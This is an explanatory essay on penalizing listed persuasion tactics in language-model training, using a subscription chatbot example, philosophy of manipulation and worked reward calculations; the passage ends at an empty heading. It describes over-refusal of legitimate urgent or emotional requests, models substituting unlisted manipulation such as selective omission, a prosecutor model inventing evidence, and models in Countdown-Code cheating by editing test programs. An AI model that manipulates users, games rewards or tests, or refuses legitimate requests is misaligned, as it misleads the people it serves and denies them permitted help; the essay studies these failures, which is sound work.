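# Penalizing listed persuasion tactics in AI training: substitution and over-refusal

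## How tactic penalties work and what they are suspected of causing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can change what people believe and buy, and many developers want to keep them from doing so through manipulation. One proposal is to list the persuasion tactics that count as manipulative, such as making someone feel guilty or inventing a deadline, and to lower the model's score during training whenever it uses one. The tactics on the list are *listed tactics*, and the deduction is a *tactic penalty*. Critics worry that the model may switch to manipulative tactics that aren't on the list, and that it may stop saying emotional or urgent things that are legitimate.

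### Training by reward

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next piece of text. Developers then shape its behavior with *reinforcement learning*. Over many rounds, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure assigns each reply a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that replies with high rewards become more probable.

A developer training a chatbot to get users to renew a subscription could set the reward at 1 when the user renews and 0 when the user doesn't. This is an *outcome reward* because it depends on the result of the conversation, not on how the chatbot achieved it. An outcome reward can also be based on a shift in the listener's belief or on the user's approval.

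Approval is expensive to collect for every reply, so developers usually train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict it. Human raters compare replies to the same message and pick the best. The reward model gives each reply a score, and training adjusts the scores until they match the raters' choices. For two replies A and B with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

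$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It offers little protection against manipulation by itself, because manipulation also works on raters. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that raters may not notice a manipulative technique, or may even score a reply higher because of it, as with flattery.

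### Where the penalty enters

A tactic penalty changes the number that the algorithm tries to raise. In its general form the reward becomes

$$r = R_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda \sum_{k} x_k$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one conversation and $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is the outcome reward. For each tactic $k$ on the list, $x_k$ is 1 if a *detector* finds the tactic in the chatbot's text and 0 if it doesn't. The detector is either a classifier built for the purpose or another language model instructed to act as judge. The sum $\sum_k x_k$ is the number of different listed tactics the detector found, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each.

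In a hypothetical example, a message with a false deadline and a guilt trip gets 60 out of 100 users to renew, while a plain notice with the price and the end date gets 45. Without a penalty, the average rewards are 0.60 and 0.45, so training favours the message with the pressure tactics. With λ at 0.3 and both tactics detected, that message's average reward falls to 0.60 − 0.3 × 2 = 0, so training favours the plain notice.

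Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models with almost exactly this reward. One model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The outcome reward was the rise in that probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting, and λ was 0.3. A sceptical juror started at 0.1, so the prosecutor could gain at most 0.9, and the penalties for three detected tactics would cancel even that. Since $x_k$ cannot exceed 1, repeating a tactic did not add to the penalty. A prosecutor who invented six pieces of evidence in a trial was penalized the same as one who invented a single piece. Tactics with no $x_k$ of their own were not penalized.

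In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot, against 23 rules, including bans on threats, on claiming to have feelings and on building a relationship with the user. Participants saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then marked whether it had. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations and used most of them to train a rule model, which estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Sparrow's reward combined the average rule score with a score for what raters preferred, minus a small deduction for length and a large one for bad formatting. A detector's output can therefore be a probability instead of a yes or no. Most of the 23 rules had little to do with persuasion, and the researchers did not try to make the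 list complete.

Developers can also train on pairs of replies instead of a numerical reward. Each prompt has a preferred reply and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a reward model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the comparison with imitation of the preferred replies. Supervised fine-tuning uses only imitation, so it needs no rejected replies. For the subscription chatbot, the preferred reply might be a plain renewal notice and the rejected reply the same notice with a guilt trip added, in which case the "rejected" label acts as the tactic penalty.

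Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, made such pairs from 1,000 news articles. For each propaganda article, they had Meta's Llama 3.1 write a neutral version of the same thesis, and for each neutral article they had it write propaganda. They applied the "rejected" label to whole articles and used their list of six propaganda techniques to count those that remained after training, so this is a looser kind of tactic penalty than one that penalizes each technique separately.

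### How good the detectors are

A penalty can only act on tactics that the detector flags. Wei and colleagues gave their judging model the prosecutor's text with the name, definition and an example of one tactic, and asked it to answer 1 or 0 for whether the text used that tactic. The judge could not reliably spot invented evidence this way, so they had it compare the text with the numbered evidence and extract each specific fact missing from that evidence. Doctoral students then reviewed the verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. Checking existing verdicts, instead of judging the text independently, may have raised that figure.

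*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a judging model at Google DeepMind. The model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples with expert labels, but 57.3% of the time on a set of difficult cases, where human labellers saw no manipulation in about three of every ten replies it flagged. The researchers deliberately filled this set with borderline material, so it exaggerates the everyday error rate. But on a small sample of these cases, experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance would predict. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in the tactics themselves, and a better detector would not remove it.

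Jose and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each technique and give examples of the classifiers' mistakes. One marked the sentence "So thankful to be safe; praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, an appeal to national or group feeling. Another marked a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language. Neither sentence is propaganda, but a training run that penalized each technique would have lowered the model's reward for both.

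### What the lists contain

El-Sayed and colleagues broadly mapped the ways an AI system can persuade, from flattery and a humanlike voice to deception. Akbulut and colleagues took from this map the eight manipulative cues that experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics judged most important for tracking threats to a person's ability to deliberate. Wei and colleagues extended an existing catalogue of persuasion techniques to 42 strategies, labeled 11 "misaligned" and allowed the rest. Jose and colleagues used the six most frequent techniques in a collection of annotated news articles, leaving out repetition because their detector processed one sentence at a time.

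| List | Listed tactics | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Appeals to guilt; appeals to fear; othering and maligning; doubt in one's environment; doubt in one's own perception; false promises; social conformity pressure; false urgency or scarcity | Testing a finished model |
| Wei and colleagues | False information; misrepresentation; false promises; rumours; threats; social punishment; creating dependency; discouragement; belief coercion (dictating what the listener should conclude); authority impersonation; procedural manipulation (misstating the rules of the decision) | Penalty in the reward |
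| Jose and colleagues | Name-calling; loaded language; doubt; appeal to fear; flag-waving; exaggeration or minimization | Counting techniques before and after training |

No tactic appears by name on all three lists, and the lists differ in substance as well as wording. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to guilt and fear as manipulative cues, whereas Wei and colleagues permit "negative emotion appeal" and give guilt and fear as examples. They also permit time pressure and scarcity. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Google DeepMind's "appeal to fear" requires a danger that the speaker has exaggerated or made up, so an accurate warning would pass. Its definition of false urgency covers pressure that comes from "emphasising a limited timeframe", and the deadline doesn't have to be false. If the subscription really does end on Friday, a strict reader could still flag the chatbot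 for stressing the deadline, although the same message would pass under the list from the Old Bailey experiment.

The lists also serve different purposes. Procedural manipulation, such as a prosecutor misstating the burden of proof, matters a great deal in a courtroom but much less in a sales chat. Wei and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive.

### What companies have disclosed

Little is public about whether AI companies train their commercial models against lists like these. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues proposed using manipulation classifiers as reward models and penalizing manipulative mechanisms directly in training. They thought this was technically feasible because Jigsaw, which developed a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. The later Google DeepMind study used its eight cues to evaluate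 the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, not to train it.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has argued for relying less on lists. Its earlier "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should behave, consisted of standalone principles. The January 2026 version explains Anthropic's reasons, so that models would "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". The Decoder highlighted Anthropic's example of a rule that can backfire: always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Anthropic worries that training on even a narrow rule like this can change a model's behaviour well outside the cases the rule was meant for. *Claude's Constitution* still allows clear rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

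The essay *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes the constitution's rule of thumb on manipulation, which is that it is a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person would be upset to discover. This test covers methods nobody has thought to name, but it is much harder to turn into an $x_k$. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticize and revise its own answers during training. However, Shany noted in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document gives little context on how it enters the training process. An outsider can't rule out that a tactic penalty plays some part in that training.

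### Substitution

*Substitution* occurs when penalizing listed tactics causes a rise in unlisted manipulative influence. Manipulative influence, roughly as Akbulut and colleagues define it, bypasses a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion supplies facts and reasons the person can examine.

The subscription chatbot's pressure message now earns no reward. Suppose the chatbot tries another message, which praises the yearly plan, omits that a cheaper monthly plan would suit this user better, and gets 55 renewals in 100. None of the eight cues covers selective omission, although the wider map by El-Sayed and colleagues includes it as cherry-picking. The message therefore earns the full 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the honest notice, and training favours it. This would be *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on the objective as written but fails to do what the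 designer wanted.

Two other results can look similar. In plain suppression, the manipulation disappears and no other manipulation replaces it. The chatbot sends the honest notice, and renewals fall from 60 to 45 because the other 15 had depended on pressure. In a broader loss of persuasive ability, the chatbot also becomes worse at making an honest case, perhaps because it no longer mentions features that the user would value, and renewals drop to 35.

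We can't tell from the number of renewals alone which of these has happened. If it stays at 55 after the penalty, the chatbot may be hiding the cheaper plan, or it may have learned to explain the product better, as the designer hoped. The number can also fall during substitution, if the new manipulation works less well than the old. Someone has to examine how the chatbot persuades customers, including methods that the training detector ignores.

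Because substitution is defined causally, testing for it requires comparing the penalized model with a second model that went through the same training without the penalty. Comparing the model before and after training isn't enough, because rewarding persuasion can increase manipulation even without a penalty, as it did in the Old Bailey experiment. If unlisted manipulation is higher in the penalized model than in the second model, the difference is substitution. If it rose equally in both, the outcome reward caused the increase.

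El-Sayed and colleagues also raise the possibility of a "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to avoid a behaviour may make that behaviour easier to elicit with the right prompt. They consider it unclear how far the effect exists. It would bring back the listed tactic rather than cause a switch to an unlisted one.

### Over-refusal and excess suppression

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless, legitimate request. Suppose a user asks the subscription chatbot for help with a message urging her brother to renew his health insurance before it lapses on Friday. The deadline and the risk are both real. If the chatbot declines because the message would pressure him, it over-refuses.

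A refusal can be right. If the company told the chatbot to warn users falsely that their photos would vanish at midnight, the chatbot should decline. Refusal rates alone therefore show little, and a test for over-refusal needs requests that people have already judged legitimate. Glaese and colleagues noted in their work on Sparrow that a chatbot that answers every question with "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful.

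*Excess suppression* is the wider loss of legitimate speech. It includes over-refusal and also answers that the penalty makes worse, which a count of refusals would miss. For example, the chatbot might write the message to the brother but leave out the date, or qualify the risk so heavily that he puts off reading it. It might also write to a grieving customer in a cold, bureaucratic tone.

A penalty can suppress legitimate speech because the detector flags an innocent sentence by mistake or because the definition of a listed tactic is too broad. Better detection would help only with the first problem. A penalized chatbot may also show over-refusal and substitution at once, for example by leaving the true deadline out of a renewal notice (over-refusal) and not mentioning the cheaper plan (substitution).

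## Where a list of tactics and manipulation come apart

Even a detector that recognized every listed tactic perfectly would miss some manipulation and penalize some legitimate speech, because a list of tactics only approximates what its designers want to prevent. In legal philosophy, Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) treats a rule as a generalization that serves a purpose but fits it imperfectly. His essay *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible people from driving. The rule is *under-inclusive*, meaning that it misses cases its purpose covers, such as a reckless forty-year-old. It is also *over-inclusive*, because it stops a careful fifteen-year-old from driving.

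Suppose $L$ is the set of messages that contain a listed tactic and $M$ is the set of messages that manipulate. The under-inclusion is $M \setminus L$, the manipulative messages that contain no listed tactic, and the over-inclusion is $L \setminus M$, the messages that contain a listed tactic but don't manipulate. When the subscription chatbot praises the yearly plan without mentioning the cheaper monthly one, its message is in $M \setminus L$. If urgency is on the list, the message urging a brother to renew his insurance before Friday is in $L \setminus M$. Substitution requires messages in $M \setminus L$ that the model can switch to, but their existence doesn't show that training will make it switch. Excess suppression begins with the penalties on $L \setminus M$. Lengthening the list shrinks $M \setminus L$ and usually enlarges $L \setminus M$, since most persuasion tactics have honest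 uses.

How much the misfit matters depends on how strictly people apply the rule. A waiter who lets the guide dog in because it won't bother anyone is treating the sign as a rule of thumb. If he turns it away, he is treating the sign as what Schauer calls an entrenched generalization, a rule whose wording gives him a reason to act even where its purpose doesn't. A tactic penalty is about as entrenched as a rule can be, because the formula subtracts λ whenever $x_k$ is 1, whether or not the message impaired anyone's reasoning.

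Schauer doesn't regard such rules as defective for that reason, as DeCew points out in a review of the book. A police officer enforcing a 55 mph limit only has to measure speed, while one told to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what is safe. A developer might accept some misfit between the list and manipulation for similar reasons. A judging model can check for a named tactic more easily than for manipulation in general, and the developer can see afterwards why a message lost reward. Whether the misfit is acceptable depends on how large it is, which in turn depends on what manipulation is.

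### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. It then adds that making someone feel guilty for preferring a course of action may not be manipulative if that course is seriously immoral.

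*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. For Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to move one of her levers away from the setting the manipulator considers ideal. He rejected defining manipulation by "some list of inherently manipulative influences", because the same technique can be brainwashing in one context and behavior therapy in another. His 2025 version, the "Mistake Account", also covers pressure that makes people act against their better judgment.

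In Noggle's 1996 account, whether someone manipulates depends heavily on their intention. According to Noggle, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate anyone, although what he does may be worse. A detector that has only the text can't distinguish him from a cynic who uses the same words. It is also unclear how the account would apply to a chatbot that has never formed a view about what its listener ought to feel. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* identifies a similar gap for human speakers, because Noggle's definition doesn't specify whether their view of the ideal must come from any effort of their own.

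Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition keeps the ideals but changes the test. It counts direct influence as manipulation if it makes a person fall short of those ideals in ways that typically go against her self-interest, or probably do in the present case. A list of tactics would then need to account for the listener's circumstances. Praise for a yearly plan might be harmless to a customer who will use it all year but manipulative towards one who is about to move abroad.

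In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike believes that she ought to feel guilty. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, but it seems not to be under Noggle's 1996 definition, because Mike is moving Janice towards what he thinks is the right feeling. Under a list that includes appeals to guilt, what Mike does counts as manipulation, and an appeal to guilt would also count if Janice had done something terrible.

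Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If they are right, guilt trips, threats and peer pressure often aren't manipulation, because the target usually knows what is going on. A list of conspicuous tactics would then include many cases that aren't manipulation and miss the quiet methods that matter most.

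Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, used Janice's case against the view that manipulation must be hidden. A defender could reply that Janice, who knows what her father is doing, simply acted on a bad reason. Klenk's other objection is harder to answer. On this view, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation whenever the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has done the same thing. The hidden-influence test is also hard to apply in training, since transcripts seldom show what the user noticed.

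On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he preferred "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care.

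An outcome reward comes close to building in the indifference Klenk describes, because no term in the reward formula depends on whether the message gave the user a reason to renew. A tactic penalty rules out some methods without changing how training selects among the others. Even the plain renewal notice might count as manipulative on Klenk's account, since training would have replaced it with any message that scored higher. That seems a fair criticism of the training set-up, but it gives a developer little help in deciding which messages to penalize. Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that indifferent influence is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with small children.

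According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. If they are right, neither a list of tactics nor a one-sentence principle will match it exactly. Cass Sunstein, who wants a legal right not to be manipulated, thinks an approximate definition is good enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. This is probably the best argument for a list, but it supports a short one that covers only the clearest abuses.

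Akbulut and colleagues made a similar compromise. They drew on Noggle, Barnhill, Klenk and the hidden-influence account to define manipulation, then counted their eight cues as a proxy for *process harm*, the harm of subverting someone's reasoning whether or not that person ends up worse off.

### Five cases against a simple list

Suppose a list names appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and urgency, and the detector flags them from the wording alone. The table sorts five difficult cases, with a plain renewal notice for comparison.

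| | Manipulative | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed** | Invented urgency, such as a false deadline | A true warning that frightens people into evacuating; guilt voiced in a sincere request for an apology |
| **Unlisted** | True statistics chosen to mislead; silence about a serious drawback | A plain notice with the price and the end date |

All four accounts condemn the invented deadline, so it belongs on the list. It gives the user a false belief, will probably cost her money, and works only while she doesn't know the truth. Whoever sends it doesn't care whether it shows her a good reason to renew.

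In the evacuation example, an official tells the residents of a street that a wildfire will probably reach them by nightfall and that anyone who stays may die. They leave because they are afraid. The danger is real, leaving is in their interest, and the official has hidden nothing. Klenk's definition leaves a little room for doubt, because it would cover an official who was ready to tell any story that emptied the street and told the truth only because it worked best. It would still be perverse to train a model not to write the warning.

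The request for an apology might read, "You read my diary to your brother, and it hurt. I'd like you to say sorry." The writer wants the recipient to feel guilty, and the recipient has good reason to. Janice had done nothing wrong by booking a holiday, but Mike could have used much the same tone with her. A detector would have to know what the recipient had done to tell the two messages apart.

An accurate statistic can mislead. The subscription chatbot might tell a hesitant user that 90% of customers who have stayed for five years recommend the service. People who disliked it left long ago, so the figure is a poor guide to whether she will like it. Noggle counts true but irrelevant facts as manipulation when the speaker uses them to lead someone astray, because this violates an ideal of relevance.

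One complication is that every speaker has to choose how to present the facts. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients choose it more often when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of such framing argue that the surgeon must put it one way or the other. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the surgeon to a passenger on a crowded subway car, who can't avoid bumping into people but has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival out of the door. The comparison seems right about blame, but it doesn't help much with detecting manipulation, because a deliberately slanted description and an innocent one can contain the same words.

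Omissions are even harder to catch with a list of tactics. One of Noggle's cases is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that a very high percentage of the donations goes to overhead, including large salaries. No sentence in the appeal is false, so a detector would need a record of the relevant facts to find which ones the message left out. The judging model in the Old Bailey experiment checked for the opposite problem, invented evidence. Not every omission is manipulative, either. A company probably wrongs nobody by sending a renewal notice that doesn't mention its app's lack of a dark mode.

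### When an emotion fits the facts

The evacuation and the apology both depend on the claim that emotions can be correct or incorrect responses to a situation. Roughly, Noggle holds that a negative emotion such as fear is fitting when someone wants something to be true, believes that it is false or unlikely, and is right about that. Particular emotions have further conditions. If Mary has to cancel a picnic, Peter can fittingly feel sad. If Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her instead, he is manipulating Peter.

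If manipulation moves an emotion away from what fits the situation, a speaker who produces a fitting emotion isn't manipulating. In Noggle's example, a speaker vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that the listener will feel sad enough to take their suffering as seriously as it deserves. He calls this a non-rational kind of counselling. Emotions also direct attention, as when fear makes people notice an approaching tornado. A resident who read the wildfire warning and felt nothing would arguably have understood it less well than her frightened neighbour.

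But fear's power over attention also supports the objection that even a fitting fear can keep a person from deliberating. Noggle takes his view of attention from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who wrote that an emotion limits the information a person takes into account, the inferences she draws and the options she considers. The resident might drive off along her usual road without checking whether it is open. Someone who has just read a true account of what an uninsured accident costs might buy the first policy she sees.

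On Noggle's account, an emotion should make things stand out only as much as they are relevant, which already answers part of this objection. In another of his examples, Jill is anxious about possible layoffs at work. Her partner Jack brings them up while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that the anxiety will make her give in. Jill's fear about her job is well founded, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. An appeal to a well-founded emotion can therefore be manipulative if the emotion is irrelevant to the decision being made.

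The remaining case is fear that is well-founded and relevant but so strong that the listener stops thinking. Whether this does harm seems to depend more on how much time the listener has than on the emotion. When a fire is a few hours away, focusing only on leaving is useful, and a long comparison of options could be fatal. The same narrow focus hurts someone buying a twelve-month insurance contract, who could easily have waited a day. So the objection shows that fitting emotions are not always harmless, but it does little to justify penalizing every appeal to fear, since the fire warning and the insurance pitch might be equally frightening. It is often better to add what the frightened reader is likely to overlook, such as which roads are open or how long she has to cancel the policy.

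### Adding "false" and "unwarranted"

More careful drafting would remove much of this over-inclusion. If the list named "false urgency" and "unwarranted fear", the true deadline and the wildfire warning would both be allowed. Google DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear already includes a qualifier of this kind. A defender of lists can therefore argue that these examples show only careless drafting.

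Checking a claim works best where someone has already recorded the facts. A company records when each subscription ends, so a detector with access to its database could check a deadline almost mechanically. In an open conversation, this is often impossible. If a user asks for help with a message to her flatmate and explains that the landlord wants an answer by noon, the detector has nothing to check the deadline against except her statement.

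Checking whether an emotion is unwarranted is much harder than checking whether a claim is false. How much fear is warranted depends on how likely and how serious the danger is, and on the listener. A stark warning about losing health insurance is appropriate for someone who would have no other cover, but needlessly alarming for someone whose new employer will insure him from the day the old cover ends. Noggle conceded in 1996 that there is no decision procedure for relevance, a problem he connected with artificial intelligence research, and no settled criterion for which emotion a situation calls for. Language models judge relevance far better than the programs of that time could. But reasonable people still disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and some of the measured detector errors occur in cases where human judges also disagree.

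Applying Noggle's own definition would require knowing even more. If Smith makes Jones very angry, an observer can't decide whether this was manipulation without knowing how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his words to have. Noggle thought such judgments were so difficult between strangers that he recommended teaching people to examine their own intentions instead of trying to punish manipulation.

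With the qualifiers in place, the detector could penalize the sentence "Your cover ends on Friday, and one accident could ruin you" for one customer and permit it for another, so it can no longer rely on surface features. The list still looks like Schauer's speed limit, but the detector's task has become closer to "ensure safe driving". Schauer treats rules largely as devices for allocating power, and the qualifiers transfer power from the people who wrote the list to the judging model. The developer also loses some of the predictability that made a list attractive. That loss may be acceptable, since penalizing accurate evacuation warnings is plainly worse, but a list that depends on this much judgment has lost much of its advantage over a general principle.

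Qualifiers also don't reduce under-inclusion and can increase it. Suppose the discount on the yearly plan really ends on Friday, but the company will offer it again on Monday. An entry for "false urgency" would not cover a chatbot message that stresses the Friday deadline and leaves out the Monday offer, although an entry for "urgency" would. The designers could add another entry, "leaves out facts the listener needs", which would cover this message, the charity's appeal and the five-year satisfaction figure. But that entry doesn't specify a technique, and someone would have to decide which facts each listener needs.

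## The argument that a penalty causes substitution

A list of tactics leaves some manipulation unlisted, but that doesn't settle what a model will do once listed tactics lower its reward. It might simply become more honest. The argument that it will switch to unlisted manipulation needs four premises:

- Training still rewards influence after the developer adds the penalty.
- Some unlisted manipulative behavior earns that reward.
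- Training can find this behavior.
- The penalty on listed tactics doesn't also discourage it.

If all four hold, substitution should follow.

Substitution would be a case of specification gaming, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides into two overlapping kinds: flaws in the reward itself, and gaps in the training environment that let the system bypass the task. Substitution mostly results from a flawed reward. The Old Bailey experiment may also contain a little of the second kind, because after training the prosecutor wrote lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which suit a language model playing a juror better than a human juror.

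### The nearest unblocked strategy

The best-known version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the website Arbital. He imagines an AI system whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it switches to cocaine. When they penalize every known drug, it starts looking for a new one. When they penalize forcing drugs on people, it plans to pay humans to do it. If a penalty excludes the option that is best by the system's criterion, the next-best option is often a similar one that just escapes the penalty.

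Yudkowsky expects this under three conditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion. Second, the space of options must be too rich for the designers to describe everything that resembles X. They could check every square in tic-tac-toe, but not every possible sales message. Third, the system must lack a complete specification of what its designers value. A chess program has one, because its code defines which final positions count as wins.

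Reinforcement learning meets the search condition in a limited sense, because it makes high-scoring replies more probable even if the model never plans. Conversation clearly meets the richness condition. It is less clear whether a language model lacks an adequate idea of what its designers value, and the main counterargument depends on the answer.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of this in a comment on the entry. But he doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes something and relies on an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". The Old Bailey reward has almost exactly that form, although the experimenters were studying misalignment, not building a product.

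### A worked example

A small calculation shows what a penalty does when all four premises hold. Developers rarely let a model pursue reward without restraint. They usually also subtract an amount that grows as the model moves away from its starting behavior. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of a message $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

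$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and β (beta) sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting behavior. The solution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a large β little changes, and with a small β the reward dominates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution, except that their β is the inverse of this one. Actual training algorithms only approximate it.

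Suppose a chatbot can send a fear appeal, a selection of true but misleading facts, or a balanced argument. At the start, it sends them with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. They earn outcome rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Only the fear appeal is on the list, and a penalty of 1 reduces its reward to 0.

| | Fear appeal | Selective facts | Balanced argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
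| β = 1, no penalty | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| β = 1, penalty | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.2, no penalty | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.2, penalty | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.1, no penalty | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| β = 0.1, penalty | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

With β at 0.1, the penalty practically eliminates fear appeals, and selective facts go from 15% of messages to 89%, which is a large substitution. But the balanced argument also rises, from 2% to 11%. Both unlisted options grow by the same factor, about 5.8, because the penalty reduces only the fear appeal's term in $Z$, so the other two terms are divided by a smaller total. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 2.7.

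The penalty itself doesn't favor unlisted manipulation over honesty. The ratio of selective facts to balanced arguments is $(0.1/0.7)\,e^{0.4/\beta}$, where 0.4 is the difference between their rewards. This ratio doesn't depend on the penalty. It is about 7.8 when β is 0.1 and close to 1 when β is 0.2. A developer who responded to the selective facts by doubling the penalty on fear appeals would not change it.

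Substitution can also occur while fear appeals and selective facts become less common overall. Together they fall from 98% of messages to 89% when β is 0.1, and from 82% to 52% when β is 0.2. Whether the listener is better off depends on how harmful the selective facts are compared with the fear appeals they replaced, and whether she is less likely to notice them.

The formula does not depend on how similar the tactics are, whereas Yudkowsky's story does. Selective facts replace fear appeals because their reward is almost as high, and they would do so even if the two tactics had nothing else in common.

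### Testing the premises

Training with the general penalty formula still rewards influence, because the formula includes $R_{\text{outcome}}$. Other kinds of training need not reward it. For example, training only on pairs of renewal notices, one with a guilt trip and one without, doesn't reward renewals at all. Training on user approval is somewhere in between, because approval isn't a sale but flattery can still raise it.

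If the three messages in the example earned the same outcome reward and a penalty eliminated fear appeals, selective facts would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, and balanced arguments from 70% to 87.5%. Removing the reward for influence is therefore an obvious remedy, but it would not appeal to a company that wants its chatbot to make sales.

The Old Bailey experiment gives some support to the premise that unlisted manipulation earns reward. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 conversations to see which of their 42 strategies were associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief, after correcting for differences between cases, prompts and models. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but all three are on the list. Among the permitted strategies, logical appeals and anchoring were also associated with larger shifts. Anchoring means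 giving the listener a first figure against which she judges what follows, and it would be manipulative on Noggle's account if the figure is irrelevant. At least one questionable permitted tactic was therefore associated with more persuasion, although a correlation can't show that the tactic caused it.

The reward for unlisted manipulation also matters. Suppose selective facts earned 0.4, slightly less than the balanced argument. With β at 0.1, their share after training would still be about 5% with the penalty, compared with 0.1% without it. This meets the definition of substitution, but the chatbot would use selective facts only half as often as it did before training. Substitution is a serious problem only if the unlisted manipulation works better than the honest alternative. Otherwise, the penalty mostly produces honest persuasion or a chatbot that persuades less.

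Training can only reinforce what a model at least occasionally does. In Shapira and colleagues' result, the change in a behavior's frequency contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its starting frequency, so a behavior that starts out rare gains little. If selective facts started at a frequency of 0.001 in the example, and the difference were added to the starting frequency of the balanced argument, the penalized chatbot would make a balanced argument 93% of the time at β = 0.1. Actual training is even less likely to reinforce rare behavior, because a message that the model never produces during training can't be rewarded.

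Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a small share of cheating examples can lead some models to cheat in later training. They gave models some numbers and a target, and asked for a calculation that reaches the target using each number once. The models also returned the program that tests the answer, so they could cheat by changing either the test or the problem. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on this task. The researchers then repeated the training with models first fine-tuned on 15,599 example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. Two models that had not learned to cheat before now cheated on more than 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

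Selective presentation of facts is much more common than rewriting a test program. Advertisements, campaign speeches and cover letters are full of it, and language models learn from such text. A model will probably start selecting facts during training without any special preparation. More elaborate manipulation, such as building a false impression over twenty messages, may be much harder to discover through training. A penalized model that hasn't discovered it could look safe, and the manipulation could then appear after longer training or in a more capable model.

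### What the formal theories add

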